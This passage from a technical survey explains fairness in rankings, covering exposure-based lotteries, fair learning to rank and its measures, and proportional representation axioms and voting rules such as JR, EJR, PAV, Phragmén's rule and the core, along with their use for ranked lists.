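A lottery of either kind offers fair chances instead of a fair result. That is a serious drawback in an election, which takes place once. A job site, by contrast, may draw thousands of rankings a day, so each applicant's exposure will approach its expected value. But each employer may see only one list. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a query gets the same ranking. Suppose the first page has room for three applicants and the site uses the lottery between all men first and all women first. If attention still follows the discount over all six places, the lottery satisfies equal exposure exactly, yet every first page shows only one gender.

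How lopsided the lists are depends partly on how the table of placement probabilities is decomposed into rankings, which the fairness condition does not constrain. In the alternating lottery with equal odds, the best man and the best woman each have a probability of one half for places 1 and 2, and the other pairs share places 3 and 4 and places 5 and 6 in the same way. One decomposition uses the rankings M W M W M W and W M W M W M, in each of which the less exposed group gets 75% of the other's exposure. Another uses M W W M W M and W M M W M W, in which the less exposed group gets 85%. Both decompositions give every applicant the same expected exposure and have the same expected gain, so the linear programme does not favour either.

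*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) points out that when a lottery meets a quota for the top k places only on average, the number of places a group gets typically has a standard deviation of about √k. On a page of ten, that is about three places, so a lottery that averages five women per page can still produce many pages with two or eight. This can be a problem in recruitment, where the law may require every list to be fair.

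Gorantla and colleagues keep lotteries because a fixed order is unfair to individuals. If two men have almost the same estimated relevance, it always puts the one with the higher estimate first, even though the difference may be an estimation error. Their method therefore guarantees each applicant a minimum probability of appearing on each page and requires every ranking it draws to meet the group quotas on every page. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition cannot ensure that every ranking meets the quotas, since it may split a table that meets them into rankings that do not. The new algorithm works if any two groups are either disjoint or nested.

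Meeting the quotas loses some relevance, but the expected gain is at least (v(1) + … + v(k)) / (k × v(1)) of the best possible, where k is the length of the blocks to which the quotas apply. This bound is 81% for blocks of two and 45% for blocks of ten. In experiments, the loss compared with earlier methods was at most 6%. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) needs only an order of the items, not relevance scores, so its method also works when scores are missing or biased. It proposes axioms that only one lottery satisfies, and every ranking in that lottery meets the quotas for the top k places.

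### Exposure limits on a consensus of voters

Another option is to show everyone the same ranking and limit how unequal its exposure may be. In *Fairer Together*, Cachel and Rundensteiner (2023) do this for the Kemeny rule, which aggregates rankings by Kendall tau distance. They divide the least exposed group's mean exposure by the most exposed group's and require this ratio to reach a chosen minimum. They compare this requirement to the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which the least favoured group's rate of positive outcomes should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's.

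Suppose all voters rank the six applicants by relevance. The Kemeny ranking is then M M M W W W, with an exposure ratio of 0.55. If the minimum ratio is 0.8, the closest permitted ranking is W M M M W W. Moving the top-ranked woman above all three men contradicts the voters on three of the 15 pairs and raises the ratio to 0.896. This ranking would fail a quota of two women in the first four places, but it meets the exposure limit because one very good place makes up for two bad ones. With a minimum of 0.9, no ranking of these six would qualify.

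Cachel and Rundensteiner find the best permitted ranking with an integer programme, EPIK. It has a yes-or-no variable for every pair of candidates, recording which ranks higher. A candidate's position is the total number of candidates minus the number ranked below it, and this position determines the candidate's exposure. A faster method, EPIRA, starts from the result of any voting rule and moves candidates in the least exposed group up until the ratio is high enough. It then restores the original order within each group, which never increases the distance to the voting rule's result.

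The experiments used 30 artificial elections with 12 voters and 20 candidates, a minimum ratio of 0.9, and six sets of real rankings, including those from three Irish constituencies in the 2002 election. Both methods met the minimum in all the artificial elections, while the plain Kemeny rule nearly always fell short. The share of voters' pairwise preferences satisfied by the consensus fell by up to nine percentage points. The drop was largest when voters agreed strongly on an order that gave one group little exposure.

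One comparison method, which resembles random dictatorship, draws one voter's ranking at random and adjusts it to give each group proportional representation. It satisfied the fewest pairwise preferences, and Cachel and Rundensteiner object that it puts one voter above all others. The objection is fair if a single draw is final, but over many draws every voter has the same chance of deciding the ranking. A consensus ranking does not give voters with unusual preferences that chance.

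### Positions as goods to be divided

Exposure helps an item only if the right people see it. A job site could give women and men equal exposure while showing women mainly for low-paid jobs and men mainly for well-paid ones. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) therefore measure impact, which in their main model is the expected number of users who see an item and find it relevant. They also object that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to merit rather than to its square or some other function of it.

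Their alternative comes from the theory of fair division, which studies how to share goods among people with different tastes. Here, the goods are the positions in all users' rankings, which are divided among the items. Saito and Joachims impose two requirements. Envy-freeness requires that no item would have more impact if it had another item's positions. Dominance over uniform ranking requires that every item have at least as much impact as in a random order, and that at least one have more.

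Exposure by merit can give an item less impact than it would have in a random order or in another item's positions. Suppose there are two users and two items, and only the first place in each user's list gets attention. Item 1 has relevance 0.8 for user 1 and 0.5 for user 2, while item 2 has relevance 0.3 and 0.4. The items' total relevance is 1.3 and 0.7, so exposure by merit gives item 1 all of user 1's first place and 30% of user 2's. Item 2 gets the remaining 70%, for an impact of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Its impact would be 0.35 in a random order and 0.42 in item 1's positions.

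| Method | Impact of item 1 | Impact of item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure by merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Maximise the product | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The last row shows Saito and Joachims' proposal, which maximises Nash social welfare, the product of the items' impacts. The product is zero if any item has no impact, so the method gives every item some impact. Here it gives each item one user's first place. When only first place counts, the solution always meets both requirements. When more places count, it is guaranteed to meet them only approximately, and only if every item has several close substitutes.

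In simulations with 100 users and 50 items, Saito and Joachims varied how strongly demand concentrated on popular items. At the highest concentration, 80% of the items lost more than a tenth of the impact they would have had in a random order when lists were sorted by relevance, compared with 40% under exposure by merit and almost none when the product was maximised. However, maximising the product gave users less relevant lists.

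This approach depends on lists that differ between users. If everyone sees the same list, or draws from the same lottery, an item's impact is its exposure times its relevance, which is fixed. Relevance then does not affect which lottery maximises the product of the items' impacts, and that product is largest when all exposures are equal. Each of the six applicants would get an exposure of 0.55, even one whom hardly any employer wanted. The method also treats users only as a source of impact for items. In the library example, if users look only at first place, it would put each article first in a third of draws, whether two or three users wanted it.

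### Exposure in learning to rank

All these methods re-order items whose relevance is already known or estimated. If the estimates are biased against a group, exposure by merit reproduces the bias. FAIR-PG-RANK, which Singh and Joachims introduced in 2019, addresses fairness while the ranking model is still learning. It maximises

average gain − λ × average disparity

over the training queries, where disparity is the amount by which a group with more merit exceeds its permitted exposure, and λ sets the importance of fairness.

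The model gives each item a score s, then fills the ranking from the top down. At each position, it draws one of the remaining items with probability proportional to exp(s). For each query, the algorithm samples several rankings and adjusts the model so that those with a better balance of gain and disparity become more likely.

Singh and Joachims tested this on artificial data in which relevance was the sum of two features, but the second was always recorded as zero for the minority group. As λ increased, the model learned to ignore the faulty feature. The 2018 linear programme became less fair as the weight on fairness increased, because it used ordinary relevance estimates that relied on that feature. On real credit data with gender as the group, FAIR-PG-RANK could also reduce disparity, with some loss of ranking quality.

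Disparities in opposite directions do not cancel out when averaged over queries, but a few queries may still be very unfair even when the average is low. Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, found such outliers when they examined the method query by query. Solving the linear programme inside the training loop would make every query's lottery fair, but for n items it requires optimising n² probabilities at each step. Dinh and colleagues replace the strict condition with a fairness objective that is faster to optimise and can handle more than two groups.

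Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, argue that training should focus on the top K positions when those are the ones that matter, for example when an employer interviews only the top K candidates. They define an item's exposure as exp(s), where s is its score, divided by the sum of exp(s) over all items. For each group, they add up the exposure of its members in the top K and divide by the size of the whole group. The training penalty is half the squared difference between the two groups' values. Whether an item is in the top K changes abruptly with its score, which makes training difficult, so their algorithm, KSO-RED, estimates the score at the cut-off and replaces the abrupt change with a smooth curve. The trained model needs no group labels to rank new items.

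Zhang and colleagues used 20 million film ratings each from MovieLens and Netflix. They split the films into two groups in three separate ways, by whether they were horror films, whether they were documentaries, and whether they came out before or after 1990. They compared seven methods on the top 50, 100 and 200 results. At the same level of measured disparity, KSO-RED generally had the best normalised DCG, and its advantage was clearest on shorter lists. KSO-RED handles only two groups, and even the shortest list tested was five times as long as a page of ten results.

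Its measure of exposure depends on the scores as well as the order they produce. If two items have scores of 2 and 0, their exposures are 0.88 and 0.12. With scores of 0.2 and 0, they are 0.55 and 0.45, although the ranking is the same. A model can therefore lower its measured disparity by moving scores closer together, without changing the ranking people see. Restricting the measure to the top K limits this effect but does not remove it.

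### How reliable the measures are

Other fairness measures have worse defects. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, examines many of them and finds that some cannot reach their best or worst score with any set of recommendations, some can require division by zero, and one can rate every system as perfectly fair. This last measure is the share of items recommended at least a required number of times, which is the number of recommendation slots divided by the number of items, rounded down. If 100 users each see ten films from a catalogue of 2,000, there are 1,000 slots, so the required number rounds down to zero and every film passes.

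Measures that combine fairness with relevance are not dependable either. In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) worked out the best fairness that the data allow at each level of relevance, chose a balance between the two, and measured each system's distance from it. They did this for four recommenders and three re-ranking methods on six datasets. The existing measures, including Saito and Joachims' measure of envy, agreed with this distance only inconsistently. The disagreement was greater on larger datasets and when relevance was measured by normalised DCG or another order-sensitive measure.

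Averaging the fairness and relevance scores can also select the wrong system. In one illustration, a very fair system with low relevance has the highest average, 0.55, but lies 0.58 from an equal balance. Another system averages only 0.50 but is closer to that balance, at a distance of 0.38. The distance still depends on the measures of fairness and relevance used and the weight given to each. Rampisela and colleagues studied only fairness to individual items, so their results do not establish how well the measures for groups perform.

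## Representing voters who agree

Quotas and exposure limits divide places or attention among items, so a list can meet them even if many readers find nothing they want in it. Voting theory instead uses the ballots to determine which groups of voters have a claim to a place.

### When a group deserves a place

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proposed the basic requirement, justified representation (JR), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. A committee of k items chosen by n voters satisfies JR if, in every group of at least n/k voters who all approve some common item, at least one voter approves an item in the committee.

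The threshold is n/k, the number of voters per place when the n voters are divided equally among the k places. If the voters form k equal blocs that each want a different item, the committee has exactly enough places to include every bloc's item.

Suppose 100 voters choose ten items. Sixty approve the same ten items, and the other forty all approve ten others. Approval voting selects only the majority's items, because each has 60 approvals and each of the others has 40. The JR threshold is 100/10 = 10 voters, so a group four times that size gets no item it approves.

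JR applies to every possible group, and 100 voters can form more than 10³⁰ groups. It can still be checked quickly by counting, for each unselected item, the voters who approve it but approve nothing in the committee. If any count reaches n/k, those voters have a valid complaint. Otherwise no group does, because the members of such a group would all be counted for the item they share. In the example, the count for any of the minority's items is 40, so one count is enough to reject the committee.

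A committee that satisfies JR always exists, and a greedy procedure finds one. In each of k rounds, it selects the item approved by the most remaining voters, then sets aside everyone who approves it. Suppose that at least n/k voters who share an item remained after k rounds. Their item was available in every round, so each selected item must have had at least n/k approvers among the remaining voters. The k rounds would then have set aside all n voters, which contradicts the assumption that some remained.

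The value n/k is called the Hare quota. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, point out that JR with this quota is weak when there are few places. With one place, it has an effect only if all voters approve a common item. They therefore study the Droop quota, under which a group deserves a place if it has more than n/(k + 1) members, or a majority when there is one place. The threshold cannot be lower, because k + 1 groups of exactly n/(k + 1) voters could each want a different item, and there are only k places. Ireland, Malta and Australia use the Droop quota in national elections.

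With room for two articles, users 4 and 5 in the library example fall just short of the Hare quota of 5/2 users. But they exceed the Droop quota of 5/3, so under that quota the screen must include their article c. In experiments with several models of how voters approve items, Casey and Elkind found that the Droop versions of JR and of a stronger axiom were often considerably more demanding than the Hare versions.

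### When one satisfied member is enough

JR treats a whole group as represented once one member is satisfied, which is a common objection to it. This is less of a problem than it seems, because JR also applies to the remaining members. If forty voters approve the same item and the threshold is ten, at most nine of them can be left without an approved item in the committee.

The more serious weakness is that JR never entitles a voter to a second item. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, a selection satisfies JR whether it gives the majority nine items and the minority one, or the majority one and the minority nine. Aziz and colleagues describe a case with three places to fill, in which 98 voters approve a and b, one voter approves only c, and one approves only d. The greedy procedure selects c, d and only one of a and b.

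Two stronger axioms guarantee larger groups more representation. Both apply to any group of at least ℓ × n/k voters who agree on at least ℓ items, for every whole number ℓ up to k.

- Extended justified representation (EJR), which Aziz and colleagues introduced together with JR, requires that at least one member of the group approve ℓ or more selected items.
- Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires that the members between them approve at least ℓ selected items.

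In the example, the majority is large enough for six items and the minority for four. Voters within each group have identical ballots, so both axioms require this 6 to 4 division.

Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues (2016), in *Proportional Justified Representation*, proposed PJR because EJR can rule out an attractive committee. In their example, eight voters choose four items. Voters 1 to 4 each approve one item, all different. Voters 5 to 8 each approve a different one of those four items, and all of them also approve two others, x and y. Selecting the first four items gives every voter one approved item, and each item represents exactly two voters. But voters 5 to 8 are half the electorate and agree on two items, so EJR requires that at least one of them approve two of the selected items. PJR accepts the committee because these four voters together approve four selected items.

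This flexibility weakens the guarantee for individuals. For example, if forty voters share four items but otherwise differ, and the threshold is ten, PJR allows a committee in which each of them has only one item. EJR requires at least one of them to have at least four. With that voter set aside, one of the rest must have at least three, and this repeats as long as thirty or more remain. The same reasoning then applies for two items and for one. So ten more voters have at least three items, another ten at least two, and another ten at least one, while the last nine may have none. The average is at least 1.6.

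### Scores with diminishing returns

Many voting rules choose the committee with the highest total score. Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer, described a general form of such rules in 1895. A voter's first approved item in the committee adds w₁ to the score, the second adds w₂, and the j-th adds w_j:

score of a committee = sum over all voters of (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_x),

where x is the number of selected items that the voter approves. Proportional approval voting (PAV) uses the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In the example, the majority's j-th item therefore adds 60/j to the score and the minority's j-th item adds 40/j.

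| j | Majority: 60/j | Minority: 40/j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 5.7 |

The ten largest numbers are those of at least 10, six in the majority's column and four in the minority's, so PAV divides the places 6 to 4. Other weights give other divisions:

| Rule | Weights | Majority to minority | Always satisfies JR | Always satisfies EJR |
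|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 1, 1, 1, … | 10 to 0 | no | no |
| PAV | 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 6 to 4 | yes | yes |
| Geometric weights, halving | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 5 to 5 | yes | no |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 1, 0, 0, … | any, with at least one each | yes | no |

Lackner and Skowron describe approval voting and Chamberlin–Courant as opposite extremes, with PAV as a compromise. If the weights halve with each further selected item that a voter approves, they fall so fast that group size hardly matters. The two groups then take turns, and each would get fifty of a hundred places if there were enough items.

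*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives a short version of the swap argument that shows why PAV satisfies EJR. Suppose a committee violates EJR, so that ℓ × n/k voters share ℓ items but none of them has ℓ items in the committee. Then at least one shared item, c, is missing from the committee. Adding c as an extra item raises the PAV score by at least 1/ℓ for each of these voters, and so by at least n/k in total.

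The committee now has one item too many. Removing an item lowers the score by 1/x for every voter who approves it, where x is the number of selected items that voter approves. Each voter who approves a selected item therefore contributes 1/x to the losses for x items, or 1 in total. The losses for all k + 1 items add up to at most n, so the smallest is at most n/(k + 1). This is less than the gain of n/k, so the swap increases the score, and PAV would not have chosen the original committee. The same argument works for the Droop quota.

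The argument fails if some weight w_j is greater than 1/j, because a voter can then add more than 1 to the removal costs. Aziz and colleagues prove that a Thiele rule with w₁ = 1 satisfies JR if and only if no w_j exceeds 1/j. A rule with geometric weights 1, 1/p, 1/p² and so on therefore satisfies JR only if p is at least 2. PAV is the only Thiele rule that satisfies EJR.

PAV also gives the average member of a group more approved items than EJR requires. For the forty voters who share four items, Becker and colleagues' results imply an average of more than three selected items each, compared with the 1.6 that EJR requires.

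Finding the committee with the highest PAV score is NP-hard, but the swap argument leads to a faster method. It starts with any committee and swaps items as long as a swap raises the score by at least 1/k². Casey and Elkind prove that this takes polynomial time and satisfies EJR even with the Droop quota. Another method adds items one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. This also produces a ranking, but Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues show that it can violate JR once there are six or more places. In a ten-place example from Aziz and colleagues with 1,199 voters, the JR threshold is 119.9 voters, yet 120 voters who all want the same item get nothing they approve.

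### Phragmén's shared loads

The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén, a contemporary of Thiele, took a different approach. Each selected item carries a load of 1, which its approvers share, and the rule tries to keep any voter's load from growing too large. In the sequential version, all voters start with a load of zero. At each step, the rule calculates for every remaining item

(1 + total load its approvers already carry) / number of approvers,

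and selects the item with the lowest result. That result becomes the new load of each of its approvers.

In the example, the majority's j-th item brings each majority voter's load to j/60, and the minority's j-th item brings each minority voter's load to j/40. The items with the lowest loads are the ones with the highest values of 60/j and 40/j, so Phragmén's rule also divides the places 6 to 4. Every voter ends with a load of 0.1.

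The two rules can disagree when the groups approve some of the same items. Suppose all 100 voters approve three additional items. Both rules select these three, which leaves seven places. PAV counts each group's next item as its fourth, so the gains start at 60/4 and 40/4, and PAV divides the seven places 5 to 2. Phragmén's rule adds the same load of 0.03 to every voter for the three common items and divides the remaining places 4 to 3. The majority's proportional share of the seven places is 4.2, so Phragmén's division is closer. Both committees satisfy EJR, so EJR gives no reason to prefer either one.

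In other elections, PAV has the advantage. Sequential Phragmén always satisfies PJR, even with the Droop quota, but it can violate EJR.

Phragmén's rule suits decisions made one after another because it doesn't require information about later decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2026) adapts it, PAV and a third proportional rule to series of decisions. In one experiment, the researchers trained preference models on people's answers to ethical dilemmas, with separate models for different countries, and used the models as voters. The proportional rules distributed utility more equally across demographic groups than a single global model did.

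### Voters who almost agree

PJR and EJR guarantee a group ℓ items only if its members share ℓ items, and large groups rarely agree on that many. In *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, Brill and Peters (2023) proposed stronger versions, PJR+ and EJR+, which give a group of ℓ × n/k voters the same guarantees as long as its members share one unselected item. PAV satisfies both because the swap argument uses only one missing item.

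Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, give a principled reason to prefer the stronger versions. In one example, four voters choose a committee of six items. Voters 3 and 4 approve four items, all in the committee. Voters 1 and 2 both approve x and y, and voter 1 also approves z. The committee includes x and z but not y.

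Voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate, enough for three items, but they agree on only two. EJR therefore requires that at least one of them have two liked items in the committee, and voter 1 does. If voter 2 comes to like z as well, voter 2 is better off, but the two voters now agree on three items and neither has three in the committee, so the same committee violates EJR. PJR has the same defect. The committee violates EJR+ and PJR+ from the start, because both voters like y, which is missing.

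Dong and Peters require that a fair committee stay fair when voters approve more of its members, a property called monotonicity. They add three other conditions:

- If voters form parties with identical ballots, each party must get at least its proportional share of places, rounded down, provided it has enough items.
- Deleting an unselected item must not make a fair committee unfair.
- Nor may a voter who withdraws approval from everything except some selected items.

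Any standard of proportionality that meets all four conditions must be at least as strict as PJR+. To prove this, suppose a committee violates PJR+, so that a group large enough for ℓ items shares an unselected item, but its members together approve fewer than ℓ selected items. Now suppose that all other unselected items are deleted, each member of the group approves every selected item that any of them approves, and everyone else approves exactly the rest of the committee. By the conditions, none of these changes can make a fair committee unfair. But the result is an election between two parties in which one has fewer places than its share, so the original committee was also unfair.

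If one also assumes that only the number of selected items a voter approves matters, not which ones, the same reasoning leads to EJR+. These results justify the stronger versions on grounds beyond convenience, although someone who cares whether each item represents equally many voters can reject the last assumption.

EJR+ is also easier to check than EJR. For each unselected item and each ℓ, the check counts the item's approvers who approve fewer than ℓ selected items, and the committee fails EJR+ if any count reaches ℓ × n/k. With ℓ = 1, this is the check for JR. Checking EJR means looking for groups of voters who all approve the same ℓ items, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five items from a hundred.

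| Axiom | What a group of ℓ × n/k voters must share | What it must get | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| JR (ℓ = 1 only) | one item | one member with at least one item | fast |
| PJR | ℓ items | ℓ items between them | hard |
| EJR | ℓ items | one member with at least ℓ items | hard |
| PJR+ | one unselected item | ℓ items between them | fast |
| EJR+ | one unselected item | one member with at least ℓ items | fast |

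### Groups that share no missing item

EJR+ still does not protect a group whose members want different items that are missing from the committee. Dong and Peters show an EJR+ committee of six in which two of the four voters have only one item between them, although a group of their size would merit three.

The core, a stronger requirement that Aziz and colleagues adapted from game theory, covers such groups. A committee is in the core if no group of at least t × n/k voters can propose t items that give every member more approved items than the committee does. In an example from Becker and colleagues, four voters choose eight items. Voters 1 and 2 share two items and each also wants one item of their own, while voters 3 and 4 share six items. One committee with the highest PAV score contains the two items that voters 1 and 2 share and the six that voters 3 and 4 share. But voters 1 and 2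 are entitled to four places, which could hold their two shared items and both of their individual items, giving each voter three approved items instead of two. The committee is therefore outside the core, but it satisfies EJR+ because no missing item has both voters' approval.

Becker and colleagues proved in 2026 that a committee in the core always exists, which had been an open question for years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with them, and a computer has checked the theorem for the Hare quota. The proof gives each voter a budget of 1 to divide between a reserve and payments to the selected items the voter approves. The reserve must be at least as large as any single payment. No selected item may receive more than n/k, and the voters who approve an unselected item must together hold less than n/k in reserve.

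If such payments exist, no group can improve on the committee. Suppose a group proposes another set of items, and each member pays their old amount for each item they keep and their full reserve for each new one. Every member would have more approved items than before, so each would pay at least their whole budget of 1. But each kept item can receive at most n/k and each new one less than n/k, so the group is too small to claim that many places. PAV corresponds to dividing each budget equally. In the example, voters 1 and 2 would then each pay 1/3 for each of their two shared items, so each item would receive 2/3, which exceeds the limit of 1/2. The new rule allows unequal payments, and a version based on swaps finds a committee in the core in polynomial time, although checking whether an arbitrary committee is in the core remains hard.

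Even the core protects groups only from underrepresentation. Suppose sixty voters approve the same ten items and each of the other forty approves a different item. None of the forty belongs to a group that meets the threshold of ten voters, so the sixty may take all ten places, although their proportional share is six. Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Lower Quota*, call overrepresentation a largely overlooked question.

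## Proportional representation at every cut-off of a ranking

JR, EJR and the core apply to a committee of a fixed size, but users stop reading a ranking at different points. Every prefix therefore has to be a proportionally representative committee, and each one contains the one before it.

### Committees that only grow

A voting rule is committee monotone if adding a place to the committee never removes an item. That is, W(k), the committee of size k, is a subset of W(k + 1) for every k. Skowron and colleagues turn any such rule into a ranking rule by putting the one item that W(k) adds to W(k − 1) in position k. Conversely, any ranking rule becomes a committee monotone rule if we select its first k items as the committee of size k.

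Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, give the example of a hotel website whose "show more" button should add ten hotels without removing any of the first ten. Not every rule preserves earlier selections when the total grows. In 1880, the chief clerk of the US census office noticed that Alabama would get eight seats in a parliament of 299 but only seven in a parliament of 300.

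PAV is not committee monotone either. Suppose ten voters submit these ballots:

| Voters | Approved items |
|---|---|
| 2 | a |
| 3 | a, c |
| 3 | b, c |
| 2 | b |

With one place, PAV selects c, which has six approvals. With two places, it selects a and b, which give every voter one approved item and score 10, while c with a or b scores 9.5. No ranking can match both selections. A ranking that starts with c leaves two voters without an approved item in the first two places, and one that starts with a or b leaves five voters, instead of four, without an approved item in first place.

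Rules that add one item at a time, such as sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén, are committee monotone by construction. Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR for every committee size, so every prefix of its ranking satisfies PJR. In 2024, Aziz and colleagues knew of no stronger guarantee for approval ballots compatible with nested committees.

### What a group can claim at each length

Skowron and colleagues define how much of a prefix a group deserves. If a group makes up a share α of the voters, and its members all approve the same λ items, its justifiable demand in the first k places is

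min(⌊αk⌋, λ),

where ⌊αk⌋ is αk rounded down. A group with 25% of the voters and three common items can claim one place in the top four, two in the top eight and three in the top twelve. It can never claim more than three, however long the list.

A ranking meets the demand if the group's members approve, on average, at least that many of the first k items. This is stricter than EJR, which requires only one member to reach the target, and sometimes no ranking can do it. Suppose six voters approve {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b, c}, {c} and {a, c}. Each item then has three approvers, half of the electorate, who can claim one of the first two places. The ranking a, b, c gives them the following averages:

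| Group | Approved items in the top two, by voter | Average | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers of a (voters 1, 2, 6) | 1, 2, 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Approvers of b (voters 2, 3, 4) | 2, 1, 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Approvers of c (voters 4, 5, 6) | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

The three items are interchangeable, so every ranking leaves one group with an average of 2/3. The other lengths meet every group's demand, because no item has the six approvals needed to claim first place, and the first three places contain all the items. Skowron and colleagues define the quality of a ranking as the lowest ratio of average to demand for any group at any length, so the best possible quality here is 2/3. The top two items still satisfy EJR, since voters 4 and 6 each approve one of them.

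Deciding whether some ranking meets every demand is NP-hard. Skowron and colleagues prove this using the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some set of s points in a network touches every link. In their networks each point has three links. Each point becomes an item, and each link becomes a voter who approves the two points at its ends. Additional voters all approve one extra item and nothing else, and there are just enough of them that any three voters with a common item can claim one of the first s + 1 places. The extra item needs one of these places, which leaves s for the points. If these s points miss a link, the item at either end of that link has three approvers, one with no approved items in the first s + 1 places and two with at most one each. Their average is then at most 2/3, which is too low to meet their demand. A ranking that meets every demand therefore identifies s points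 that touch every link.

### How the rules perform

Another measure of a rule is how far down the list a group must read before its members have λ approved items on average. Under exact proportionality, a group with a share α of the voters would reach this point at position λ/α. Approval voting guarantees that a group with 75% of the voters reaches it within 1.5λ positions, rounded up, but it guarantees nothing to groups with half the voters or less.

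The sequential rule with halving weights gives the best guarantee for small λ. Every voter starts with a weight of 1, which halves whenever the ranking adds an item the voter approves. The rule always adds the item whose approvers have the greatest total weight. If a group shares λ items but its members approve fewer than λ of the ranked items on average, then at least one shared item is still available and the group's total weight is more than αn/2^λ. The approvers of the next item added have at least this much weight, so halving removes at least αn/2^(λ+1) from the total weight of all voters. That total starts at n, so the rule can add an item in this situation at most 2^(λ+1)/α times.

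For a group with 25% of the voters, the bounds that Skowron and colleagues prove are as follows:

| Average number of approved items | Exact proportionality | Halving weights | Phragmén | Sequential PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 84 | 128 |
| 3 | 12 | 64 | 244 | 512 |
| 10 | 40 | 8,192 | 804 | 3,872 |

The bound for halving weights grows exponentially with λ, so it becomes the worst of the three for groups that want many items.

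These are worst cases, and the rules usually did far better in experiments on 315,500 real and artificial elections. Halving weights, Phragmén's rule, sequential PAV and its reverse version never gave a group less than half of its justifiable demand in these experiments. The next table shows how often each rule left at least one demand unmet, including demands that no ranking could have met. In the spatial model, voters and items are points on a map, and voters approve every item within a certain distance of them.

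| Rule | Real ballots | Spatial model | Two groups with identical ballots in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 9.8% | 79.5% | 82.9% |
| Sequential Chamberlin–Courant | 42.6% | 91.3% | 69.8% |
| Halving weights | 4.9% | 17.3% | 12.1% |
| Phragmén | 6.0% | 42.7% | 0.2% |
| Sequential PAV | 5.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Reverse sequential PAV | 5.0% | 41.2% | 0.0% |

Halving weights did best in the spatial model but worse than PAV and Phragmén with two groups, whose sizes it largely ignores.

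Reverse sequential PAV starts with all the items and repeatedly deletes the one whose removal lowers the PAV score least, so it fills the ranking from the bottom. LiquidFeedback, a platform on which political parties and other organisations debate and vote on proposals, uses it to order competing proposals. Its developers wanted to stop "noisy minorities", small groups of very active participants, from flooding the list. However, *Reverse Sequential Proportional Approval Voting Rule* (2026) proves that in the worst case the rule's quality can be zero, despite its good experimental results. In the paper's counterexample, the members of a group all approve several shared items, and they also approve many others. Deleting a shared item barely lowers the score while the members still have the others, so the rule deletes the shared items first. It later deletes the others as well, which leaves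 the group with no approved items in a prefix where it has a justifiable demand.

### Voters who rank the items

When voters rank the items instead of approving them, the ballots don't show where approval ends. Voting theorists look instead for solid coalitions, which are groups of voters who all rank some set of items above everything else, though they may disagree on the order within it. The philosopher Michael Dummett proposed proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) in 1984. If a solid coalition has more than ℓ × n/(k + 1) voters, PSC requires the committee to include at least ℓ of the items the coalition supports, or all of them if there are fewer than ℓ.

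The single transferable vote (STV), which several countries use to elect their parliaments, satisfies PSC. It elects candidates who reach a quota of votes, transfers their surplus votes, and eliminates the weakest candidate when nobody reaches the quota. The quota depends on k, so a candidate who wins when there are k places can lose when there are k + 1.

Aziz and colleagues found a simple way to make any PSC rule committee monotone while preserving PSC. Their method uses the rule to select m − 1 of the m items, deletes the unselected item from every ballot, and repeats. Suppose PSC entitles a coalition to ℓ items from its set in the first k places, and the deletions have left exactly ℓ items in that set. The coalition now ranks these ℓ items above all other remaining items. Since it is large enough to claim ℓ of k places, it can also claim ℓ places in any longer list. The rule must therefore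 keep all ℓ items until only k items are left.

This method must determine the bottom of the ranking before the top, whereas the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, from the same paper, starts at the top. The rule treats every set of items as a party, with votes from the voters who rank all of its items above everything else. To fill the next place, it chooses the party with the most votes per seat, counting the new seat. It then repeats the comparison among the smaller parties within that party until one item remains, and that item takes the place.

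Suppose five voters rank four candidates. One submits a b c d, one a c b d, one c b a d, and two d a b c. The set {a, b, c} has three votes, more than any other party, and a has two of them, so a comes first. If {a, b, c} took a second seat, it would have 3/2 votes per seat, while d has 2, so d comes second. The third seat goes to {a, b, c}, and c has the strongest claim within that set, so c comes third. The rule runs in polynomial time when the ballots have no ties.

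### When nesting makes proportionality impossible

Brill and Peters apply approval axioms to ranked ballots by treating each voter's top r items as approved. A committee satisfies Rank-PJR+ if it satisfies PJR+ for every r. Such a committee exists for each size, but Aziz and colleagues prove that there is not always a ranking whose top k items form such a committee for every k.

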